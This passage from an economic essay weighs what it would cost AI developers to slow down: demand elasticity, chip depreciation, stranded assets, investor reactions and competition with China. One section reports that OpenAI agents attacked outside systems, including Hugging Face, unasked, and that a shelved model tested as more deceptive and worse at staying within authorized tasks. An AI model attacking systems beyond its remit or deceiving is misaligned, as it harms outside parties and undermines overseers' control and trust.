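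Customers would also lose from slower research, since better models would reach them later. Gan compares this loss with the loss from taking computing for safety work directly from customers. In his baseline, taking it from research causes the smaller loss if research uses more than about 64% of the computing. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026, according to the filing for its share sale. The remaining share, at least 73%, favors taking the computing from research, but it also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the true research share could be below Gan's threshold.

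### What the extra capacity would earn

In Larsen and Dean's example, the capacity for serving customers grows by a factor of 51 ÷ 19, or about 2.7. Whether revenue rises depends on how far the price has to fall before customers use all of it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. If *e* is constant, use is proportional to price^(−e), so that:

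price ∝ use^(−1/e)

revenue = price × use ∝ use^(1 − 1/e)

If the developer sells all its new capacity, its revenue is multiplied by 2.7^(1 − 1/e).

| Elasticity | Change in price | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Down 71% | Down 22% |
| 1.0 | Down 63% | None |
| 1.1 | Down 59% | Up 9% |
| 1.5 | Down 48% | Up 39% |

These figures are only an illustration, but the result depends on whether the elasticity is above or below one. Gan cites estimates that put it just above one for language models in the short run, which would make the effect on revenue small and probably positive. The elasticity may be higher in the longer run, because businesses need time to find uses for cheaper models.

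The effect on revenue also depends on how much of its computing a developer already uses for paying customers. If that share were 27%, the highest consistent with Anthropic's accounts, raising it to 51% would multiply the capacity for serving them by only 1.9. Revenue would then fall by 15% at an elasticity of 0.8 and rise by 24% at 1.5. Anthropic's revenue of about $68 billion a year would become $58 billion in the first case and $84 billion in the second. Only the higher figure would cover the $70.7 billion of computing that Anthropic has to pay for over the following twelve months.

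The formula also assumes that customers already get all the computing they want at today's price, but according to Anthropic's filing, demand has usually exceeded capacity. If customers would buy 50% more at the current price, the developer would have to cut prices only to sell capacity beyond that. With 2.7 times the capacity and an elasticity of 0.8, its revenue would then rise by 30% instead of falling by 22%.

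A full halt would make both the possible fall and the possible rise in revenue larger. If all research stopped and safeguards grew in step with customer use, customers in Larsen and Dean's example would get about 77% of the computing, roughly four times their present share. Revenue would fall by 29% at an elasticity of 0.8 and rise by 59% at 1.5.

Some of the chips would suit their new work better than others. In its filing, as Gan quotes it, Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it can assign to research or customers, but it also warns investors that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

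### Slowing down alone or together

The calculation assumes that competitors' models do not improve. If one developer slows down and the others do not, its customers will soon be able to buy better models elsewhere. Even in a good case, this could cancel the gain from extra capacity. At an elasticity of 1.5, the developer's revenue rises by 39%, but this gain disappears if competition lowers what customers will pay for each quantity of its service by 28%. Contracts would give the developer little protection. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic has to keep paying for its computing.

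A developer acting alone has one advantage, because it adds little to the total supply. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If it moved a third of that to serving customers, the supply on sale would grow by only 3% to 5% of the world's AI computing. The market price would hardly change, and OpenAI could fill the capacity by slightly undercutting competitors. It would do well as long as its models remained nearly as good as theirs.

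If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would lose customers to a much better model, and existing models would keep their value for longer. But they would all be offering more capacity at once, so each would have to accept lower prices, and whether their revenue rose or fell would depend on the price elasticity of demand across the whole market. With an elasticity near or above one, a joint slowdown looks affordable for some time. Even then, a developer that had signed contracts expecting its revenue to triple could be in trouble if revenue rose only 9%.

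Slowing down alone is therefore likely to cause small losses at first and large ones later, and how soon they grow depends on how quickly rivals improve. If rivals slowed down too, much of that risk would disappear, but the capacity that companies have already ordered would keep putting pressure on prices.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI since about the summer, and a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

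Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. He thought an extra year or two would be valuable because current models, unlike those of 2023, are advanced enough for researchers to study how alignment goes wrong.

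Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after finishing a frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Existing models stayed on sale. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. Anthropic will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

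Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in his group's model, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments, improve existing models and prepare for the postponed run.

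The shorter waiting period could have a larger effect. Lifland projects that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests writing into law, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, if it applied to every model improvement from January 2027. A waiting period delays research repeatedly, because each new model starts helping with it later. It also leaves nearly all the chips free for other work.

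elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find such waiting periods about as good as a cap on research computing, or slightly worse. A cap slows research at once, while a waiting period has more effect in the longer term, so they would combine the two if politics allowed.

If the six-week delay sets Anthropic back only a few days, it probably does the company little commercial harm. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that moving researchers to safety work was a real sacrifice. The episode shows that a developer with very large compute commitments can voluntarily postpone a training run, but it is much weaker evidence that such a company could afford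 to stop.

OpenAI has interrupted its work after safety failures. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In late September, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

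The money OpenAI had spent on training the model was a sunk cost, so it was no reason to release a model OpenAI considered unsafe. OpenAI gave up the revenue the model would have earned until a replacement was ready. In the meantime, it could use the same chips to fix the problem or to serve customers with older models. The replacement came quickly, with the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

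In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that OpenAI's failed runs, forced pauses and cancelled release set the company back weeks to months. He compares developers to long-distance runners and argues that a steadier pace might be no slower overall. That could be true of a modest slowdown that prevented such accidents, but not of a long halt. A developer also has no guarantee that more time will make its next model safe.

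### How investors reacted

The first essay appeared on a Saturday, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly supported it. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) described trading on the following Monday morning, September 14. Nvidia fell more than 3%, and Intel, AMD and Marvell fell 5% to 6%. Neoclouds, the newer companies that rent out AI chips, also came under pressure. But Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon fell about 1.6%.

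Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop building data centers and keep earning money from the ones they had. Their revenue could continue to grow as spending fell, he said, as Amazon's did when it cut back on warehouses after the pandemic. Companies that sell chips or depend on constant construction could not fall back on existing facilities in this way. However, the hyperscalers' contracts would make it harder for them to stop paying than Luria suggests.

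Luria doubted that a real slowdown was under way, since no developer had announced a halt to training. Investors had other reasons to be nervous that morning. Oil had passed $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and they expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Those pressures don't easily explain why Alphabet rose while Nvidia fell, so the contrast between the two stocks is better evidence than either price alone, though it comes from only one morning's trading.

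Stocks rose broadly after the November announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on November 30, adding about $190 billion to the company's value, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), a Korean report on the day's trading. Anthropic had sold shares to the public at $83 each less than two weeks earlier. Alphabet gained 7.4%, Nvidia 1.4%, and an index of chipmakers 2.7%.

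| Company | Morning of September 14 | Close on November 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Down more than 3% | Up 1.4% |
| Alphabet | Up almost 2% | Up 7.4% |
| Anthropic | Not yet listed | Up 15.9% |

The rise in Anthropic's shares doesn't establish that investors welcomed the delay, although some Korean commentary suggested that safety measures had increased trust in the company. The shares had fallen below their original price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) notes that they had also risen on the Friday, before the announcement. On the Monday itself, Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption meant to resist quantum computers. That news sent cybersecurity shares up sharply and may have helped Anthropic too.

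Nvidia's small gain is even harder to interpret. A chart in Bomey (2026), *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, shows that the stock had lost 47.5% between October 6 and November 20, an average of about 2% per trading day. With price moves that large, we can infer almost nothing from a 1.4% rise about a six-week delay at one of Nvidia's customers.

A share price also reflects how news compares with what investors expected. If they expected a slowdown and Anthropic announced a milder one, its shares could rise even though slowing down was costly. Neither day shows how investors would react to a binding cap, a full halt or a ban on construction. Share prices measure the effect on shareholders, leaving out most of the risk to lenders, utilities and unlisted suppliers.

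### Rivals and China

Many people in the industry think investment is a minor obstacle to a slowdown compared with competition. The technology analyst Dan Ives told investors in September that if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up. He added that China was not slowing down, and pointed to the Chinese developer Z.AI, which had raised another $5 billion that weekend. josefely (2026) argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that one country cannot successfully slow down alone. If each side fears the other will continue, each has a reason to continue even if both would prefer to stop.

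Anthropic's own documents support the point about domestic rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) takes the filing to mean that the company will let in outside evaluators but will not otherwise slow down alone, and that it would lose to competitors if it failed to use AI to improve AI. A month later Anthropic took some further steps alone, but they were small enough to be compatible with that position. In his second essay, Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

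Parrack accepts that China is a serious concern but thinks the United States has room to slow down. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing as China. He also estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. American companies could therefore match China's pace of research with a fraction of their computing and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies.

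An American lead is worth little if Chinese companies can steal American models or train their own on those models' outputs. Parrack thinks a slower pace would give developers time to protect their work, and Lifland and colleagues add that it would leave foreign companies with less advanced models to copy. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back.

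The reply works better for a slowdown of months than for one of years. Amodei puts the lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Lifland believes that making very advanced AI safe would take many years, far longer than the lead, so he thinks an international agreement is necessary. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. Parrack's computing ratio also depends on export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips, and on American companies using their computing effectively even though it is divided among competitors.

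Rivalry would make a slowdown difficult even if developers rented all their chips by the hour, so the investment is only part of the problem. Long contracts make it worse, because a developer that loses customers to a competitor still has to pay for the computing it bought to serve them. But the build-out also created the American advantage in chips that Parrack relies on. A cap on research would leave those chips available for use if China came close to catching up. If the United States alone halted construction for a long time, it would gradually lose that advantage.

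## What a change of training approach would do to the assets

Developers keep using equipment that suits their methods during a slowdown, but a new way of training models could make some of it worth much less than its owners expected. The loss would depend on which parts of a data center the new method could still use. It would also differ between land, buildings, networks and chips, which last for different lengths of time and have different uses outside AI.

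### How long each part lasts

An asset's economic life ends when it earns too little to be worth running, which for electronics usually happens before the equipment stops working. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the operators of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, run GPUs intensively for five to six years and then give them lighter work for several more. The study allows a total physical life of ten years for computing equipment, 20 for cooling and 25 for power equipment.

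| Part | Physical life | Economic life | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power supply | 25 years or more for the equipment | As long as someone wants power at that site | Other data centers, factories, sales to the grid |
| Buildings and cooling | Decades for the building, about 20 years for cooling | Often 15 to 20 years, the length of a typical lease | Ordinary computing, at much lower density |
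| Networks | Decades for fiber between sites, less for switches | Decades for fiber; about as long as the chips for switches | Any data traffic for fiber; other computing clusters for switches |
| Chips | About ten years, the last four on lighter work | Five to six years in company accounts, two to three on the gloomiest view | Some scientific computing |

Land and power are the easiest assets to reuse, because a grid connection can take seven years to get, whatever the buyer wants it for. Core Scientific, an American bitcoin-mining company, has turned several of its mines into data centers for AI chips, keeping the land and grid connections and replacing much of the rest. A remote site that runs on its own gas turbines is harder to sell, because without a grid connection the owner can't supply power to anyone else.

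A building designed for AI can house ordinary computing, but it would be a poor fit. Suppose a hall holds 100 racks that draw 100 kilowatts each, or 10 megawatts in all. If an ordinary cloud company filled the same hall with 100 racks that draw 10 kilowatts each, they would use 1 megawatt. The hall would be full, but nine-tenths of its power and cooling capacity would go unused, and the new tenant would not pay for it.

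Fiber-optic cable between cities can carry any traffic. The switches inside a data center age more like the chips they connect, and companies often assume the same useful life for both.

Chips are the most expensive of these assets and lose value soonest, so any estimate of the losses from a change in training approach depends heavily on how long chips stay valuable.

### The dispute over chip lifetimes

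When a company buys servers, it spreads the expense over the years it expects to use them, which accountants call depreciation. On $100 billion of servers, that comes to about $17 billion a year if the company expects them to last six years and $33 billion if it expects three. The company spends the same cash either way, but its profits look much better with the six-year estimate.

Technology companies commonly used to assume a useful life of three or four years for servers and now assume five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its equipment from six years to five because AI was advancing so quickly, while Meta extended that of most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years in the same reporting season.

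Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, objected in November 2025 to companies depreciating Nvidia's chips over longer than their product cycle, which he put at two to three years. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) puts Nvidia's cycle at only 12 to 18 months, which seems to strengthen Burry's case.

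But a new chip makes an old one obsolete only if buyers can get enough of the new one, and in 2026 they could not. Nvidia's H100 came out in September 2022. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that four years later it rented for $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month earlier and about half the rent of the much newer B200. The exact level is uncertain. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts actual deals in mid-October at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53.

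Even the lower price is far above what it costs to keep the chip on. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts. At the electricity price and overheads in Epoch AI's model of a data center, it uses:

1.3 × 1.14 × $0.0834 ≈ $0.12 of electricity an hour

The rent on an H100 would have to fall by more than 90% before electricity alone made the chip unprofitable to run, though a smaller fall would be enough once staff and maintenance costs are included. Operators could retire an H100 sooner if power is scarce, because at September's rents it earned about $2.50 an hour per kilowatt, compared with about $3.75 for a B200.

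Second-hand prices also suggest that AI chips have useful lives longer than three years. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracks eBay listings for two older Nvidia chips. By March 2026, the A100, released in May 2020, had lost 84% of its original price, and the V100, released in 2018, had lost more than 99%. An owner who bought an A100 at release and spread its cost evenly over six years would have valued it at about 3% of the purchase price by then, but it was listed at 16%. V100s were down to $60 each, yet a cluster of them still ran a 70-billion-parameter language model in the paper's tests.

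These prices come from a shortage, and supply could catch up. Duprey notes that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could reduce demand for older chips. H100 rents rose by nearly 60% in the year to late November, even as Nvidia's shares fell. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) mentions tight credit as a possible reason. Companies that cannot borrow to buy new chips may rent old ones instead, in which case high rents would partly reflect financial trouble.

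Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, adds that a chip can last as long as its owner assumed and still be a bad investment. He also distinguishes a chip's resale price from what it earns inside the business. The difference matters for a company like Meta, which uses many of its chips to rank advertisements rather than renting them out.

Burry's estimate of a two-to-three-year life looks too short for chips bought up to about 2022, and Cooper is right that companies can have honest reasons to expect different lives. The evidence for a longer life is much weaker for recent purchases, because owners of A100s never had to compete with a huge stock of equally old chips. The industry has bought most of its AI computing power within the past year or so, and all of that equipment will reach its fourth year at about the same time.

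### More reinforcement learning and inference

The mildest change, a shift from pre-training toward reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, is already under way. Power, buildings and chips all remain useful under it. Older chips may even gain value, because owners can use them for smaller models and simpler requests while the newest chips handle the hardest work.

A shift toward reinforcement learning would most threaten the value of the extra money owners spent to make tens of thousands of chips work as one machine. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing time goes to producing answers, which separate groups of chips can do without constantly exchanging data. Developers would still need fast links to update the model, so they would not abandon the large sites, but they would have less reason to pay extra for the next one.

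### A method that needs far less computing

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper power. Whether AI would follow the same pattern depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*.

Suppose a new method cuts the computing needed for each task by a factor of *g*, and competition cuts the price of a task by the same factor. Customers then ask for g^e times as many tasks, each of which needs 1/g as much computing. Total demand for computing changes by a factor of:

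g^e ÷ g = g^(e−1)

This assumes that the cost of renting a chip stays the same, which is reasonable once owners have had time to buy or retire chips. In the short run, the number of chips is fixed, so the saving has the same effect as a *g*-fold increase in capacity, and the owners' combined revenue changes by a factor of g^(1−1/e). With a tenfold saving, the results are:

| Elasticity | Demand for computing in the long run | Revenue from existing chips in the short run |
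|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Down 68% | Down 90% |
| 0.8 | Down 37% | Down 44% |
| 1.0 | No change | No change |
| 1.2 | Up 58% | Up 47% |
| 1.5 | More than triples | More than doubles |

The $40 billion site has revenue of $15 billion a year and avoidable costs of $3 billion. At an elasticity of 0.8, its revenue would fall to about $8.4 billion, and the owner would keep it running but not build another. At 0.5, revenue would fall to $1.5 billion, and owners would start switching off chips until the price recovered. Under these assumptions, the shutdowns would start if the elasticity were below about 0.6.

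Estimates for ordinary cloud computing fall both above and below one. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites a figure of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud customers in 2013, but more recent averages run from about 0.5 to 0.94.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used small daily price differences between companies offering the same language model and found price elasticities of demand just above one. The elasticity for the whole market should be lower, because a provider that cuts its price takes part of its new business from other providers. The researchers doubt that cheaper AI would raise total demand for computing in the short run.

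A larger price change came in July 2026, when OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced cuts of 80% for the small model Luna and 20% for the mid-sized Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, during a discount that lasted until mid-August. If that discount was also 80%, the increase implies a price elasticity of about 1.6. But most of the market share that OpenAI gained came from other developers, so the example mainly shows that customers switch readily.

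*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a model in which businesses respond to cheaper AI over several years by building more elaborate systems, with longer reasoning and agents that check their own work. Each job then uses many more tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and total spending rises. Demirer and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. By late 2025, the price of performance that was state of the art in 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, but the average price customers paid per token had hardly changed because they moved to better models.

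Smaller savings occur regularly without a change in training method. St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues describe one at Microsoft in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026). By sorting requests by length and running similar ones together, they served an hour of peak traffic with about half as many GPUs. With *g* = 2 and an elasticity of 0.8, a saving like that would reduce total demand by 13%, a minor drop for a fast-growing industry. A sudden tenfold saving would be much harder to absorb, especially for owners with another five years of chips on order.

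### The DeepSeek scare of January 2025

Investors thought they saw such a saving when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests, and DeepSeek charged roughly a twenty-seventh as much for its output. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, used 2,048 Nvidia chips for less than two months and cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure left out earlier experiments and research.

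If a good model needed so few chips, the hyperscalers' plans looked far too large. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company in American stock market history. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it.

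Spending supported Nadella's prediction. Within two weeks, the four largest hyperscalers had announced or confirmed plans to spend roughly $320 billion in 2025, up from about $250 billion in 2024. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Nvidia's shares had reached a new high by the end of June 2025.

The investors who sold were wrong about how soon demand for chips would fall. Their mistake does not prove that the elasticity is above one, because other factors were also increasing demand. Reasoning models use more computing for each answer, better models attracted new customers, and each company feared falling behind. DeepSeek's saving was also smaller than the headline price suggested, since other developers had been cutting their own costs. DeepSeek used Nvidia's chips, so the episode does not show what would happen if a better method needed different ones.

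### A method that needs different chips

Each generation of GPUs suits the models of its time. St. Amant and colleagues describe GPU designs as matched to current frontier architectures. A method that needed much more memory and less arithmetic, for example, might run on today's GPUs but leave most of their processing power idle.

A different kind of hardware would cause a larger break. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025), a catalog of AI processors, includes one that computes with light. Its makers expect later versions to beat ordinary silicon in speed and energy efficiency within a few years. Such forecasts often fail. The survey regularly drops chips that are no longer on sale, and it notes that Intel cancelled its high-end Ponte Vecchio GPU after installing it in a major supercomputer. New hardware also has to overcome the hardware lottery, since researchers have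 tuned their methods to GPUs.

If a new chip succeeded, competition would limit what owners of old ones could charge. Suppose it did the same work as an H100 at a fifth of the cost, counting both equipment and power. The H100's rent would eventually fall from $2.74 to about 55 cents an hour. That would still cover the 12 cents of electricity, so the owner would keep running the old chip but would get back only a fraction of the money originally expected. The fall would take time, because factories would need years to make enough new chips for everyone.

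The chips and much of the network equipment would be stranded. The buildings would remain usable if the new chips needed similar racks and liquid cooling. If each new chip used a tenth of the power, the owner could install ten times as many on the same electricity supply, provided the hall had room and customers wanted the extra capacity. Otherwise, some of the cooling and power equipment would also be surplus, but the owner could probably still sell the grid connection.

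### Small models on users' devices

With small models, the work would leave the data center altogether. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which fits in a good phone's memory. Demirer and colleagues found that many customers do not need the best models. People who used AI for translation or role-play mostly chose models well below the frontier, although programmers stayed close to it.

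Even so, open-source models handled less than 30% of the tokens in the same study, although they cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability. A data center also uses its chips more efficiently than a phone does, because each chip can serve many people at once, while a phone's processor sits idle most of the day. Agents that work for hours on a large codebase would soon drain a phone's battery.

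The requests most likely to move to users' devices also take little computing power to serve. In the Microsoft traffic, about 70% of requests were short and 10% were long, and a GPU could handle 14 times as many short requests at once as long ones. If all requests took the same time, the long ones would need twice as much GPU time as the short ones. Moving every short request to users' devices would then free less than a third of the GPUs. The true share is probably lower, since long requests usually take more time.

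Of these changes, only a move to devices would remove the need for data-center power and buildings as well as the chips. Sites that serve simple consumer products would be most at risk. Training would stay in data centers because developers would still have to make the small models, which they often do by having a large model teach a small one.

### Gartner's $3.5 trillion

Market conditions can also reduce the value of the assets, even if training methods don't change. In October 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) estimated that over $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could be at risk of impairment by the end of 2030 if companies kept investing at their current pace. An impairment is a write-down that a company records when an asset is worth less than the value in its accounts.

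*The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects $7.5 trillion of capital spending on AI from 2025 through 2030. Data-center owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of that period to cover the announced spending and its financing costs and earn a 12% return, but Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion. Companies that own little infrastructure will earn more than half of the money customers spend on AI, according to a forecast in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026).

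The comparison seems to overstate the shortfall. Annual spending approaches $2 trillion by 2030, so about a quarter of the total would go to equipment that has barely been used when the forecast ends. That equipment would continue to generate revenue afterward.

An owner can also miss a 12% return without needing a write-down. Under American rules, Rajgopal explains, an owner writes equipment down only if the undiscounted cash it expects from the equipment is less than the equipment's value in its accounts. If the $40 billion site brought in $11.5 billion a year, the owner would have $42.5 billion left over five years after avoidable costs. It would earn only about 2% a year but would not have to write anything down.

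*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) is far more optimistic, claiming that a new data center typically earns back its cost within a few quarters, which makes a short life affordable. Rental prices don't support such a quick payback. If an H100 cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, renting it out 70% of the time at $2.74 an hour would bring in about $16,800 a year. Its owner would need roughly two and a half years to recover the price, even at 2026's high rents. That leaves a comfortable margin if the chip lasts six years, but a risky one of about six months if it lasts three.

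Gartner expects the neoclouds to suffer most, since renting out AI chips is nearly their whole business. It predicts that more than 80% of them will lose their independence by 2030. Stronger companies would probably buy their data centers at lower prices and keep them running.

### How lenders respond before the money is committed

Lenders who worry about stranded assets can refuse to finance a project or ask for better terms. The life of the equipment matters more than a modest change in interest rates. The $40 billion site has to pay its investors $10.6 billion a year to return their money over five years with a 10% return. At a 14% return, the payment rises to $11.7 billion. If investors accept 10% but expect the site to be worthless after three years, it rises to $16.1 billion. A widespread fear that GPUs would soon be obsolete could therefore stop a project that would go ahead despite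 a large increase in interest rates.

Some borrowers do pay more. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, sold five-year bonds at 9.25% in May 2025. Investors accepted much lower rates from the hyperscalers, which can repay them from other businesses. Wang and Chen (2026) find a similar division across the industry in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*. The largest chipmakers already have high profits and the hyperscalers have strong balance sheets, while data-center developers have to worry about how long their assets will stay useful.

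Meta's four-year first lease at Hyperion suggests that companies will also pay for the option to leave early. IEEE ComSoc's *Gartner* (2025) puts the cost of keeping that $27 billion of debt off Meta's balance sheet at about one percentage point, or roughly $270 million a year. Part of that probably compensates investors for the deal's complexity, so it is not a clean measure of how much they fear the asset will be stranded.

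The industry as a whole has not moved toward shorter contracts. Alphabet has supply agreements that run through 2032, and some of Meta's leases last 30 years. Suppliers can insist on long terms because chips and power are so scarce. Fear of stranded assets seems to have influenced who pays and who carries the risk more than how much companies build. That could change quickly if the shortage ended. St. Amant and colleagues warn that investors may be near the limit of the risk they will accept, and that slow gains in efficiency would make capital more expensive or cut it off.

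### Whether owners resist afterwards

Once a company has bought the assets, the same risk gives it a reason to oppose anything that would devalue them. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a newcomer does, because the monopolist already has profits to lose.

Suppose an existing site earns $5 billion a year after avoidable costs. A site for a new training method would earn $3 billion a year after all its costs, including capital, but would cut the old site's earnings to $1 billion. A newcomer would gain $3 billion a year by building it. The old site's owner would gain the same $3 billion but lose $4 billion, so it would prefer that nobody built one. But if the owner expects a newcomer to build, it will lose the $4 billion anyway, so it would be better off building the new site itself.

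Accounting can add to the reluctance. A company that depreciated its chips over six years but replaced them after three would have to report a loss on the remaining half of their cost. Amazon recorded about $920 million in charges when it decided to retire some equipment early. The loss reflects money already spent, but executives have to explain it to investors.

Examples of outright resistance are hard to find. Microsoft offered DeepSeek's R1 on its own cloud nine days after the model's release. OpenAI passed much of its efficiency gain on to customers, and Meta wants its models to need far less computing for each task. These changes were easy to adopt because they all suited the chips the companies owned.

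How companies treat rival hardware is a harder test of whether they protect their existing assets. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own AI chips, even though they own many Nvidia chips that would lose value if their own designs succeeded. They seem to care more about lowering future costs than about protecting what they have. Nvidia has the most to lose from rival chips. In December 2025 it agreed to license technology from Groq, which makes a different kind of chip for inference, and hired Groq's founder, in a deal reportedly worth about $20 billion. Nvidia may have wanted to use the technology or to keep it from becoming a threat, and the deal alone does not show which.

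### Whether a newcomer could make the change

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* treats the depreciation of AI assets as mainly a result of competitors' progress. If a company refuses to adopt a new training method, its old assets may still lose value when a competitor adopts it.

Customer loyalty would probably not stop a newcomer. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 developers with models on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 by December, and the top model usually led for only a few months. But OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, and most businesses in the study still gave almost all their work to one model.

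If a new training method needed far less computing, a newcomer could rent enough chips to use it. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, and thousands of GPUs are available to rent at any time. A shift to small models that run on devices would suit phone makers such as Apple, which reaches customers directly and has invested far less in AI data centers than the hyperscalers. In both cases, the established companies could delay the change in their own products but could hardly prevent it.

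A method that needed new chips would be much harder to introduce. Its inventors would have to design the chip, write its software, and get space in factories that make advanced processors and memory. Alphabet and others have reserved much of that production for years ahead. Their contracts can keep out rival designs even without terms excluding them, because a factory cannot offer output it has already sold. A newcomer might have to wait for the reservations to run out or persuade a hyperscaler to give up some of its own, which would help devalue the chips the hyperscaler already had.

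## Political support for the build-out and opposition to it

A company that can't protect the value of its data centers in the market may try to do so through politics. Its allies would include the many other businesses that make money from the build-out. It would also face opposition, because the sites need land, water and a great deal of electricity in places where people live.

### Who gains from more building

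Some of these allies profit from construction and have little stake in what the chips do afterwards.

| Group | Interest in more data centers | Interest in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Strong | Strong |
| Chipmakers | Strong | Moderate, since better models attract users |
| Electric utilities | Strong | Very weak |
| Builders and their unions | Strong, but only for sites not yet finished | Very weak |
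| Lenders and pension funds | Mixed, since new sites compete with those they have financed | Weak, unless tenants need better models to pay the rent |
| States that gave tax breaks | Strong | Very weak |

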